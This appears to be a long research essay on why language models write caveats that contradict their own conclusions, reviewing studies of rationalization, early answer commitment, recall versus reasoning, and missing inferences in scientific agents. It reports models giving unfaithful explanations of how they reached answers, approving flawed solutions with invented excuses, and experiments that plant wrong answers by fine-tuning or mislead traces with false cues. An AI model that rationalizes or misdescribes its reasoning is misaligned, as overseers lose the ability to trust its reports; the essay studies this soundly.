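Differences in recall could also explain some of the flagged pairs, because rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and an honest argument from different facts can reach a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in the typical model, 52% of flagged pairs involved changed facts with no change of argument, such as two release dates for the same film. Another 18% involved a change of argument while the facts stayed the same, as with the river, which differences in recall cannot explain. The researchers suspect rationalization in the larger group too, because the facts changed in the direction that supported the answer. They also report that the model's internal state partly encoded the lean before the reasoning began. This makes rationalization the likelier explanation, but differences in recall remain a possible one for about half the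 pairs.

### When the answer settles partway through

An answer may also form during the reasoning, well before it appears in the text. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each reasoning step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the text so far had mentioned the correct answer.

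On average, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement depended more on the type of problem than on the model. It was 91.6% for one model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 4.4% for another on ProsQA, a set of planning problems.

The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping types, and 58.0% of the detections were "confabulated steps", in which the internal reading barely changes while the model keeps writing what looks like deliberation. Much of that text seems unnecessary. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step in the same response, and replacing the step with unrelated text left accuracy almost unchanged.

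It is less clear that the answer came first in all these cases. Only 1.4% of detections were of "premature convergence", in which the reading settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it, and 85% of confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence. So the 58% is better evidence that models write a lot of unnecessary text than that they have usually finished deciding.

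The study tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it cannot detect early commitment to a wrong one. This is a more serious limit for explaining conflicts between caveats and conclusions, because a conclusion is wrong when a true caveat defeats it.

### Conclusions that withstand contrary reasons

For an early answer to cause a headline–caveat conflict, it must also survive contact with a reason to drop it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They treated the probabilities that a model assigned to the options in a multiple-choice question, before any reasoning, as its prior belief. They measured the strength of the belief by its normalised entropy:

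−(1/log n) ∑ᵢ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

With n options A₁ to Aₙ, this measure is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly. For Mistral 7B on common-sense questions, stronger beliefs went with shorter reasoning that contained more arguments for the favoured option and fewer against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to end at the original answer. These are correlations, and easy questions could produce all of them.

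Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They gave one model reasoning that a different model had written, choosing cases where the reasoning was sufficient to support an answer that differed from the first model's own direct answer. The first model followed the reasoning in 56.5% to 83.3% of cases when its prior belief was weak, but in only 38% to 51% when that belief was strong. A model can therefore keep a firm prior answer even when it reads an adequate argument for another one immediately before answering.

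Larger and newer models show something similar when they grade solutions they didn't write. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning but kept the final answer. They removed a premise or a step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models, which could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, then graded the spoiled solutions.

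The models caught between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the flawed solutions. A group of 195 people solved 80.8% of an easier selection of problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions, so grading was only slightly harder for them than solving.

The models often solved the problem themselves and checked that the answers matched. Some then missed the flaw. Others noted something odd but gave a reason to accept it, which Sun and colleagues call forced rationalization. In one example, a student had to find the number of toy trucks in a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution based its answer of 20 on invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra wrote that the named principles "do not independently justify anything", but gave full marks because the rest was mathematically sufficient.

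That excuse has some basis, since the solution did mention that 20 and its double make 60. Cases like this are hard to label, and the language model that sorted the gradings agreed with human labels only 74% of the time.

The better evidence comes from an intervention on four open-weight models. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had approved and left the reasoning unchanged, but replaced the model's internal activations for the correct answer with those for that answer plus one. This reversed between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts, depending on the model, so those approvals had depended on the answer being correct. The gradings also contained much less rationalization.

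The timing, however, suggests that the verdict was not settled at the start. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe measured whether the model represented a solution as valid. In the cases where the flaw fooled the model, the probe's score began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The probe was generally unreliable on these cases, so the starting value is uncertain, but what the model wrote seems to have led it to approve the solution.

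### Could early answers just mean easy questions?

A sceptic can accept most of these results and still deny that they show rationalization. Someone who already knows that seven eights are 56 can still write out the addition soundly. Similarly, if a probe can read a model's answer early, perhaps the question was easy.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) found good evidence that a model can settle on its conclusion before writing the rest of its response. In two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor could tell it from the text, especially on easy MMLU questions that depend on recall. The models did more genuine reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.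 Moments of apparent doubt, such as backtracking, occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe also showed a large shift.

The results for small models only partly agree. Reasoning improved accuracy about equally on the sports and logic tasks, yet the probes decoded the early answer much better on sports. Li and colleagues found that internal commitment and text tended to agree least where reasoning helped most, with a correlation of −0.42. But that result depends heavily on ProsQA and was not statistically significant when they compared ranks instead of raw values.

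The sceptic is probably right about most early answers. But a question is easy in this sense whenever the model has an answer ready, and that answer can be wrong. The comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 may well be an example. Wan and colleagues found that when Mistral 7B was confidently wrong before reasoning, it tended to stay wrong afterwards. Probe results averaged over questions that a model mostly gets right can't show how often this happens. The steering experiments and the paired questions are more informative because in both, the model's reasoning supports a false answer.

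### Facts explained away and facts left standing

Even if a model does settle on a wrong answer early, it is strange for it to then write a caveat that refutes that answer, because such a caveat fails as a rationalization. Text written to support "apply for the grant" should mention the size limit but leave out the closing date, which defeats the advice, or misstate it, as the model misstated a fact when it called Messi a basketball player.

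A model can treat the same fact differently depending on whether it answers before or after giving its reasons. Xie gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When it answered first, it said no, then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986, and explained that he won it as an individual and not for his country. When it gave its reasons first, it mentioned the same prize and answered yes.

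The response that starts with "no" is what the hypothesis predicts. It includes the awkward fact with a reason to discount it, and that reason seems to be there only because of the opening answer. The river response, the grading of the toy-truck solution and the asthma advice have the same structure. In the asthma advice, the model called rising carbon dioxide a warning sign and then played it down.

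Putting the reasons first does not always prevent this, because a model can also explain away a fact that it stated before its conclusion. Asked when to watch out for vampires, the same model began its step-by-step answer by stating that vampires do not exist, but then interpreted the question as being about folklore and chose "at night". When it gave its answer first, it correctly replied that there was nothing to watch out for.

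The baker's grant is different. The answer doesn't dispute that the scheme is closed, and nothing in it suggests why the baker should apply anyway.

The closest experimental match is non-entailment, as in the response about limes, where steering fixed the conclusion but the response still stated the true premises. This shows that one of the hypothesis's two claims can hold without the other, since a conclusion can be fixed without the surrounding text being fitted to it. The match is imperfect because the steering was artificial and the premises came before the conclusion, whereas the baker's caveat came after. In some pairs of opposite questions, a model also repeated the same reasoning and failed to reverse its answer, but this was less common than changing facts or switching arguments.

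Models probably do rationalize carelessly and sometimes include a fact that refutes their conclusion. But if the hypothesis is defended this way, it no longer predicts anything about what follows a conclusion, because a supporting fact, an excuse and a plain refutation would all count as rationalization.

There is also some evidence against it. Wan and colleagues found that a model's answer was more likely to depart from its own reasoning when its prior belief was weak. When the belief was strong, the model mostly wrote reasoning that agreed with it, though strong beliefs did conflict with reasoning written by another model. If this pattern extends to caveats, a caveat that contradicts the conclusion suggests that something else shaped that part of the answer. For example, a stored description of the grant would include the closing date whether or not the date supported the advice.

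## Is one part recalled and the other worked out?

A headline and a caveat may also disagree because the model recalled one and worked out the other from the facts of the user's case. On this two-source hypothesis, the model writes neither part to defend the other.

The recalled part could be the headline. Suppose a user gives the product code of a chirping smoke alarm and asks how to stop the noise:

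> Replace the battery. A chirp every minute or so means it is running low.
>
> Note: Yours is a sealed unit, so the battery does not come out.

Replacing the battery is the standard answer to a common question. To write the note, the model had to connect the product code with a type of alarm and work out what that meant for the owner.

Or the recalled part could be the caveat. Here a user has one free Saturday to paint a bedroom and asks for a timetable:

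> Prime at 9, put on the first coat at noon and the second at 4, and you can finish by evening.
>
> Tip: Always leave 24 hours between coats.

The model fitted the timetable to the user's day, while the tip could come from any number of decorating guides.

In the alarm answer, the headline is wrong. In the painting answer, the tip may be wrong instead, because some paints are ready for a second coat in four hours. A recalled part isn't adapted to the user's case. That is a reason to suspect it first, but a weak one, because models also make mistakes in the parts they work out.

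### What counts as recall

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of reaching a right answer. "Memorization" reproduces a text almost exactly, and small changes of wording tend to break it. "Comprehension" relies on learned associations between facts and survives a paraphrase. "Reasoning" searches through intermediate steps, whose number depends on the problem. Recall, as used here, covers both memorization and comprehension, so a recalled sentence need not be a word-for-word copy. Composition corresponds to reasoning.

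A model can reach the same answer by recalling it or by working it out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of asking for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found a representation of Dallas being in Texas, which fed into a separate one of Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas concepts with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was combining two facts rather than recalling a stored answer to the whole question.

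Researchers without access to a model's internals can test for recall by editing the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that recalls its answer should tend to repeat it after a small edit that changes the question's meaning, and may fail when the question is paraphrased. A model that reasons should change its answer to fit the new meaning and still answer the paraphrase correctly.

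*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested memory directly by giving nine models the first 40% of the words in well-known riddles and asking them to continue. The models that reproduced more riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This suggests that the models recalled the answers, although stronger models might both remember more and reason better.

A general marker of recall inside a model is harder to find. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found that one direction in the activations of a 0.6-billion-parameter model separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions almost perfectly. But a classifier using only the questions' vocabulary was also right 96% of the time, so the direction may reflect subject matter more than how the model finds its answers.

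### Planting a memory and misleading a trace

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the image benchmark, investigated why reasoning models' answers sometimes contradict their traces. They proposed that the model's use of the reasoning it has just written competes with its retrieval of an answer from memory, and they tested the two against each other. Their evidence concerns traces and final answers, rather than headlines and caveats within a visible answer.

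They used open-weight models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters and kept only the questions that each model originally answered correctly. Then they interfered in three ways:

- To mislead the reasoning, they appended a false cue to the model's own trace, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and had the model continue from there.
- To corrupt the memory, they fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further, to give a particular wrong answer to the question. They chose the wrong option that the model already rated most likely. The fine-tuned model then wrote a new trace and answer.
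- To set the routes against each other, they put a false cue into the trace of a fine-tuned model. In some runs the cue and the planted memory had the same target, and in others they had different ones.

Three rates summarise the results. The reasoning perturbation success rate (R-PSR) is the share of answers that switch to the cue's target. The retrieval perturbation success rate (T-PSR) is the share that switch to the planted answer. The post-hoc explanation rate (PER) is the share in which the model gives the planted answer and also argues for it in its trace.

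R-PSR = (1/n) ∑ᵢ 1[yᵢ′ = rᵢ]

T-PSR = (1/n) ∑ᵢ 1[yᵢ″ = tᵢ]

PER = (1/n) ∑ᵢ 1[yᵢ″ = tᵢ and cᵢ″ = tᵢ]

Here n is the number of questions, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For question i, rᵢ is the cue's target, yᵢ′ is the answer after the cue, and tᵢ is the planted answer. After planting, the trace concludes with cᵢ″ and the model answers yᵢ″. The ten responses below are made up.

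| Question | Original answer | Cue's target | Answer after cue | Planted answer | Trace's conclusion after planting | Answer after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | A | C | B | C | B |
| 3 | B | D | D | A | B | B |
| 4 | D | C | D | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | D | A | B | A | A |
| 6 | B | C | C | D | D | D |
| 7 | C | B | C | A | C | C |
| 8 | D | A | A | B | D | D |
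| 9 | A | C | A | D | A | D |
| 10 | B | A | B | C | B | B |

The cue works on questions 1, 3, 6 and 8, so R-PSR is 4/10, or 0.4. The planted answer appears on questions 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, so T-PSR is 5/10, or 0.5. On three of those five questions (1, 4 and 6), the reasoning in the trace supports the planted answer, so PER is 3/10, or 0.3.

Subtracting PER from T-PSR leaves 0.2, which represents questions 2 and 9. On both questions, the trace reaches the original, correct answer, but the model gives the planted one. These cases most closely match a headline–caveat conflict, because the recalled answer disagrees with the reasoning the model composed, and the model has not adjusted either to fit the other.

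### Which source wins

Both kinds of interference changed answers in every model and subject that Wang and colleagues tested. The multiple-choice results are mostly in charts, but a smaller test on 400 free-form questions gives exact figures for four models.

| Model | Cue alone | Planted memory alone | Both, same target | Different targets: followed cue | Different targets: followed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
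| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

The wrong answer was more common when the cue and the memory both pointed to it than when only one did. Wang and colleagues infer that the model becomes more confident when both lead to the same answer. But errors would also be more common if the cue and the memory acted independently. The expected rates would then be 1 − (1 − R-PSR)(1 − T-PSR), or about 70%, 75%, 41% and 30% for the four models. The observed rates are close to these, so the results support two influences but don't show that they reinforce each other.

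In the runs with different targets, R1-Qwen-7B gave the planted answer more often when a cue pointed to another wrong answer (55.2% of cases) than when nothing opposed it (29.2%). If the cue and the planted answer had simply competed, the rate would have fallen. Perhaps the cue weakened the model's preference for the correct answer without being convincing itself, which left the planted answer as the main alternative.

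In the multiple-choice tests, both interventions worked less often on mathematics and logic than on other subjects. They also worked less often on larger models, which wrote fewer post-hoc explanations. They worked more often on distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's outputs, than on models trained with reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for right answers. Distilled models also wrote more post-hoc explanations.

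A low T-PSR suggests that a model relies less on the planted memory. A low R-PSR is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of confidence in the original reasoning, but a model that answered from memory without using its trace would also resist a cue placed there.

They then looked for the parts of the network that determine which route the model takes. For each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, they trained a probe to predict whether an intervention would succeed. The most predictive heads were in the middle layers, such as layers 12 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B.

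In that model, when a response gave the planted answer, replacing the activations of the top 5% of heads with those from before fine-tuning restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. These heads clearly affect the answer, but they may not control whether the model uses reasoning or memory. They could simply carry the planted answer, in which case restoring their old activations would remove it.

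### A planted answer and the trace around it

The example traces show how a recalled answer can lead to rationalization. One question asked which long-standing right of employees countries now protect through "occupational health, safety and environmental regulations". R1-Llama-8B originally chose healthy and safe working conditions. After fine-tuning planted "work-life balance" as the answer, the model described safe working conditions in its trace as "another strong candidate" and noted that safety regulations are common. It then dismissed the option as too traditional and chose work-life balance.

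The memory hypothesis explains where this conclusion came from, and the rationalization hypothesis explains what the model wrote around it, so both can be true of one response. They differ on cases like questions 2 and 9 in the table, where the recalled answer does not affect the text the model composed.

PER may also overstate rationalization. After R1-Qwen-7B learned a wrong location for the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, its trace started from the premise that the cycle occurs there. A trace that reasons from a planted falsehood may accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

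### Training a model to forget its shortcuts

If memory competes with reasoning, ordinary reinforcement learning has a weakness, because a right answer earns the same reward whether the model worked it out or remembered it. In the method that Wang and colleagues start from, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training favours a response according to how far its reward r exceeds the group's average:

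advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and two of eight responses reach the right answer by reasoning while the other six are wrong. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73. If four of the wrong responses had instead recalled the right answer, the mean would rise to 0.5 and the advantage would fall to 0.58. Each correctly reasoned response would then get a third as much credit as before, the same amount as each recalled answer.

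Forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL) adds an unlearning step that makes the model less likely to produce the stored answer directly from the question. The researchers trained two distilled models on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions, then tested them with a cue and a planted memory that pointed to different answers.

| Model | Training | Followed cue | Followed memory | Accuracy, maths and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
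|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | None added | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | None added | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | FARL | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% | 72.4% |

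The paper's summary figures for R1-Llama-8B are relative improvements of 47.8% in robustness to the cue and 22.8% in accuracy on mathematics and logic. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points, and ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 14.4 of them.

For R1-Qwen-7B, FARL slightly reduced accuracy on mathematics and logic compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also left the model more susceptible to the planted memory than it was before any added training, with T-PSR rising from 5.9% to 20.1%. Part of that rise may be because the model followed the cue less often, which left more cases where it could follow the memory. The rise is still an awkward result for a method meant to suppress retrieval. The evidence that forgetting helps beyond ordinary reinforcement learning is modest.

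### Do planted memories behave like natural ones?

The planted answers passed some sensible checks. Asked to answer without reasoning, the models gave the planted answer to 87.5% to 97.5% of questions, depending on the subject, and the rates were as high for paraphrased questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed. But a fact that a model learns from thousands of varied documents is connected to other facts, and eight rounds of training on a question paired with a wrong answer letter may not create those connections.

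Research on another way of inserting facts gives some reason for concern that they will turn up in answers where they don't belong. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, wrote invented facts into a lookup table attached to a small model. When a question paired a subject with the wrong relation, the model still gave a planted answer about 15% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also argue that such facts don't combine. The model correctly answered 26% of questions that required two planted facts, close to the 25% expected from its success on each fact separately. This is weak evidence for their claim, because a model that combined two facts whenever it recalled both would also score about 25%.

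The models in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* are also small and date from 2025. Since the paper found less interference in larger models, its rates probably don't carry over to today's leading systems. The experiments make a good case that memory and written reasoning can influence an answer in conflicting ways, but they don't show how often this happens when nobody has planted anything.

### One route for the sum, another for the explanation

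A model's answer and its explanation can come from different sources even when no answer has been planted, as an example from arithmetic shows. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One internal path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

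Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums. Other models also seem to have their own methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral-shaped curve, and they propose that the models add by rotating it.

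In this case, the model computed the answer and took its explanation from a familiar description. The explanation is unfaithful but consistent with the answer, because the schoolbook method also gives 95. Two sources can agree, and usually will when both are reliable. They conflict only if at least one is wrong about the particular case.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. No one could yet trace a long answer with several caveats in the same detail.

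### Correct definitions, wrong applications

The clearest behavioural evidence that a model can state a rule and then break it comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding". They argue that a person who can define a concept this well can normally use it, so exams for people can rely on a few questions, but the same exams may mislead when a model takes them.

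The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed in 40% of cases when they had to produce or edit an example of it. Their failure rate for classifying examples was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing between two options is wrong half the time, so the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples.

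In a second experiment, each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work in a separate conversation. On average, the models judged an intended example to be a non-example, or the reverse, in about 11% of cases. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models. Its errors seem to come more from consistently applying one mistaken version of a concept than from having two conflicting versions.

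These results are consistent with the model recalling the definition and working out the application. If both appeared in one answer, the definition would act as a defeating caveat. For example, a correct account of the ABAB scheme, together with the poem's line endings, would contradict the claim "This poem rhymes ABAB." But Mancoridis and colleagues asked for definitions and applications separately, so they did not measure conflicts within a response. They also did not check that the definitions were recalled. Applying a concept may just be harder than defining it, and they support the claim that people would do better with example errors, not with scores from people on the same tasks.

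*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes the word "illusion". People who can explain a task can usually do it, and the same principles guide both abilities. The paper argues that these abilities are less tightly connected in language models, so a model that explains a task well may still do it badly, but its explanation may reflect one real form of understanding. This view is close to the two-source hypothesis and fits the arithmetic result well.

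The gap between stating and applying also varies with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models identify what a person in a story knows or believes with how well they use that information to predict or judge the person's behaviour. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 27.5% of the applied ones. Across models, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. On the OpenToM benchmark, it was at most 8.5 points, and one model did slightly better on the applied questions. If the gap shrinks this much when the questions change, separate sources cannot be the whole explanation.

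### Can the wording show where a sentence came from?

A reader may feel that "Always leave 24 hours between coats" is a standard tip the model had stored, while the painting timetable isn't. Searching the model's training data would test that impression, and a few developers publish all of their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of one of the open OLMo models and returns results in about 4.5 seconds.

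The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, in dictionary order. For each position in a response, it finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the data. It then prioritises runs that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

To test the two-source hypothesis, researchers could collect conflicting answers from such a model, along with consistent answers to similar questions. For each answer they would trace the headline and the caveat separately and compute

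difference = |m(headline) − m(caveat)|

where m is the length of the longest match as a share of that part's length. If conflicts arise when a model recalls one part and composes the other, the difference should be larger on average in conflicting answers. The consistent answers are essential for comparison, because caveats are often formulaic whether or not they contradict anything.

Short caveats would be very hard to identify as copied, because short matches with the training data can occur by chance. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, traced sentences known not to appear in full in the training data. These still contained matching runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, and one run was 49 tokens long. The painting tip is about as long as an average chance match. Matches of 50 tokens or more are better evidence of copying,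 but they appeared in only 0.4% to 2.8% of the models' continuations of ordinary sentences.

The content of the long matches gives more support to the idea that warnings are recalled. Barmina and colleagues found that a sentence in an academic style often led into standard text from that genre, such as an open-access licence notice. But they tested only base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants, so their rates may not apply to chatbot answers.

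Even a long match doesn't prove recall. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can sometimes produce a passage word for word without having seen that exact text in training. Some of the examples follow an obvious pattern, such as consecutive dates. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, notes that apparent memorization after a single exposure is often a reconstruction from templates or frequent patterns. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents their tool finds as causes of the output.

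The absence of a match doesn't prove that the model composed the text either, because a model can recall a fact and reword it. Even small changes can hide a source from an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace performed poorly on code passages of more than 15 tokens after the variables were renamed, because each new name broke the match. An exact search would likewise miss a stock tip if the number of hours were different.

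Removing text from the training data and training the model again would give stronger evidence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did this for 1,000 memorized passages, deleting every exact copy to see whether a one-billion-parameter model could still complete them. Researchers could delete a standard warning and check whether the model still gave it alongside advice it contradicts. They would also have to find and remove its paraphrases, which may be impossible for advice as common as waiting between coats of paint.

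## Why would a model state a decisive fact and not use it?

A model may also write a caveat that refutes its conclusion because it never works out what the caveat implies (the missing-inference hypothesis). Suppose it recommends the 9.40 train, which reaches the airport half an hour after check-in closes. The model could have both times right, and even write them down, but never compare them and so not infer that its advice is wrong. This could happen even if it hadn't already committed to that train and wasn't repeating stock advice.

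The hypothesis doesn't require an early commitment or a second source. It is also easy to overuse, because every conflict between a headline and a caveat trivially contains an inference that the model failed to act on. The hypothesis explains more than that only if it identifies the step where the process breaks down.

AI agents often do something similar. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined agents built on three models across eight scientific domains. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result and didn't use it, and the agent revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. A language model labelled the traces, and the rate of unused evidence was highest (82%) in routine workflow tasks, where many results may not call for a change of mind. Researchers need to know exactly what each piece of evidence implies to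 find where the reasoning fails.

### Invented genes with a hidden fault

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, met that condition by simulating the systems that the agents had to investigate. Each simulated "organism" had 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. A gene's activity s is a number between 0 and 1, which the simulation keeps updating until the network settles:

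sᵢ ← σ(β(∑ⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + noise

Here wᵢⱼ is the influence of gene j on gene i (negative if it inhibits), cᵢ is the effect of any active signals, and bᵢ is gene i's bias. σ squeezes the total to between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply it responds. All the names were made up, so a model could not recall facts about these genes from its training.

Each organism had one fault, either a gene stuck high, a gene stuck low or a signal stuck on. The agent could not see the network. It could run up to 31 experiments, suppressing or boosting genes, switching on signals and reading the traits. It then had to name the fault, with no chance to revise, before attempting a "rescue" to return the traits to their healthy range.

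The seven models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5, all older than today's leading systems. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each rescued all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A rescue can compensate for the fault further along the network, so it doesn't show that the agent found the cause.

Running more experiments did not help. Sessions with more experiments than the model typically ran ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. A lack of available evidence also explains little, because the permitted experiments could identify the cause in 53 of the 60 organisms, according to a simulation of every fault and every experiment.

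An experiment counted as discriminating if the true fault and a rival explanation predicted readings more than 0.10 apart on at least one trait. On the 43 organisms where such an experiment existed, agents ran at least one before their diagnosis in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. The evidence usually came early, with a median of 16 experiments still to follow.

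The contrast between 91% and 30% somewhat overstates the failure. Organisms with rival explanations had an average of 2.3 rivals, and one discriminating result may exclude only one of them. Of the 39 organisms whose ambiguity the experiments could fully resolve, 15 needed more than one experiment to exclude every rival, so some agents in the 91% still lacked enough evidence to settle the diagnosis. Agents also seemed to barely look for such evidence. Their experiments were discriminating 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choices, a pattern the researchers liken to confirmation bias.

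### Three results against G008

In one session, the agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three directions, in its fifth, sixth and seventh experiments. Each time, one trait's reading fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, the agent diagnosed G008 anyway, and its rescue then succeeded.

The paper's appendix shows that the agent failed to use a run of consistent hints rather than a decisive refutation. None of its single-component experiments before the diagnosis separated G008 from the true fault by the 0.10 threshold, so the three results leaned against G008 without ruling it out. The decisive result came in experiment 22, when a fault in G008 should have produced a reading of 0.79 but the agent observed 0.60, and by then it could no longer change its diagnosis.

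Agents correctly diagnosed 71% of the sessions in which they pushed the true cause both up and down, 4% of those in which they pushed it in only one direction, and none of the 108 in which they never touched it. Testing in both directions may make the inference easier, but agents who already suspected the right component may also have tested it more thoroughly.

### Finding the step that fails

To find where the models failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave them excerpts from real sessions with varying amounts of help. When given one result, two possible faults and the reading each fault predicted, six of the seven models chose the right one on all 69 items, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 97%. The models also dropped a working hypothesis almost every time such a result contradicted it.

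The researchers then gave all seven models the same 43 session records, nearly all from Opus 4.6, with a median of 22 experiments per record. At first they also supplied two candidate faults and the results expected under each for every experiment. Next they withheld the expected results, and finally the candidates too. The table compares the share of correct answers with that from the models' own live sessions on the same organisms.

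| Model | Candidates and predictions given | Candidates only | Neither given | Own session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

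When the models were given what each hypothesis predicted, they could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it. Every model did much worse without those predictions. The models therefore struggle to work out what they should have observed if each hypothesis were true, which is the step between reading a fact and using it to judge a hypothesis.

The drop is larger than it looks, because the candidates-only version is close to a two-way choice. Only one of the models' 301 answers was that the evidence was undecided, so random guessing would be right about half the time. If a model reliably gets a share k of the items right and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 0.51 then means that k is about 2%, and 0.74 means that it is about 48%.

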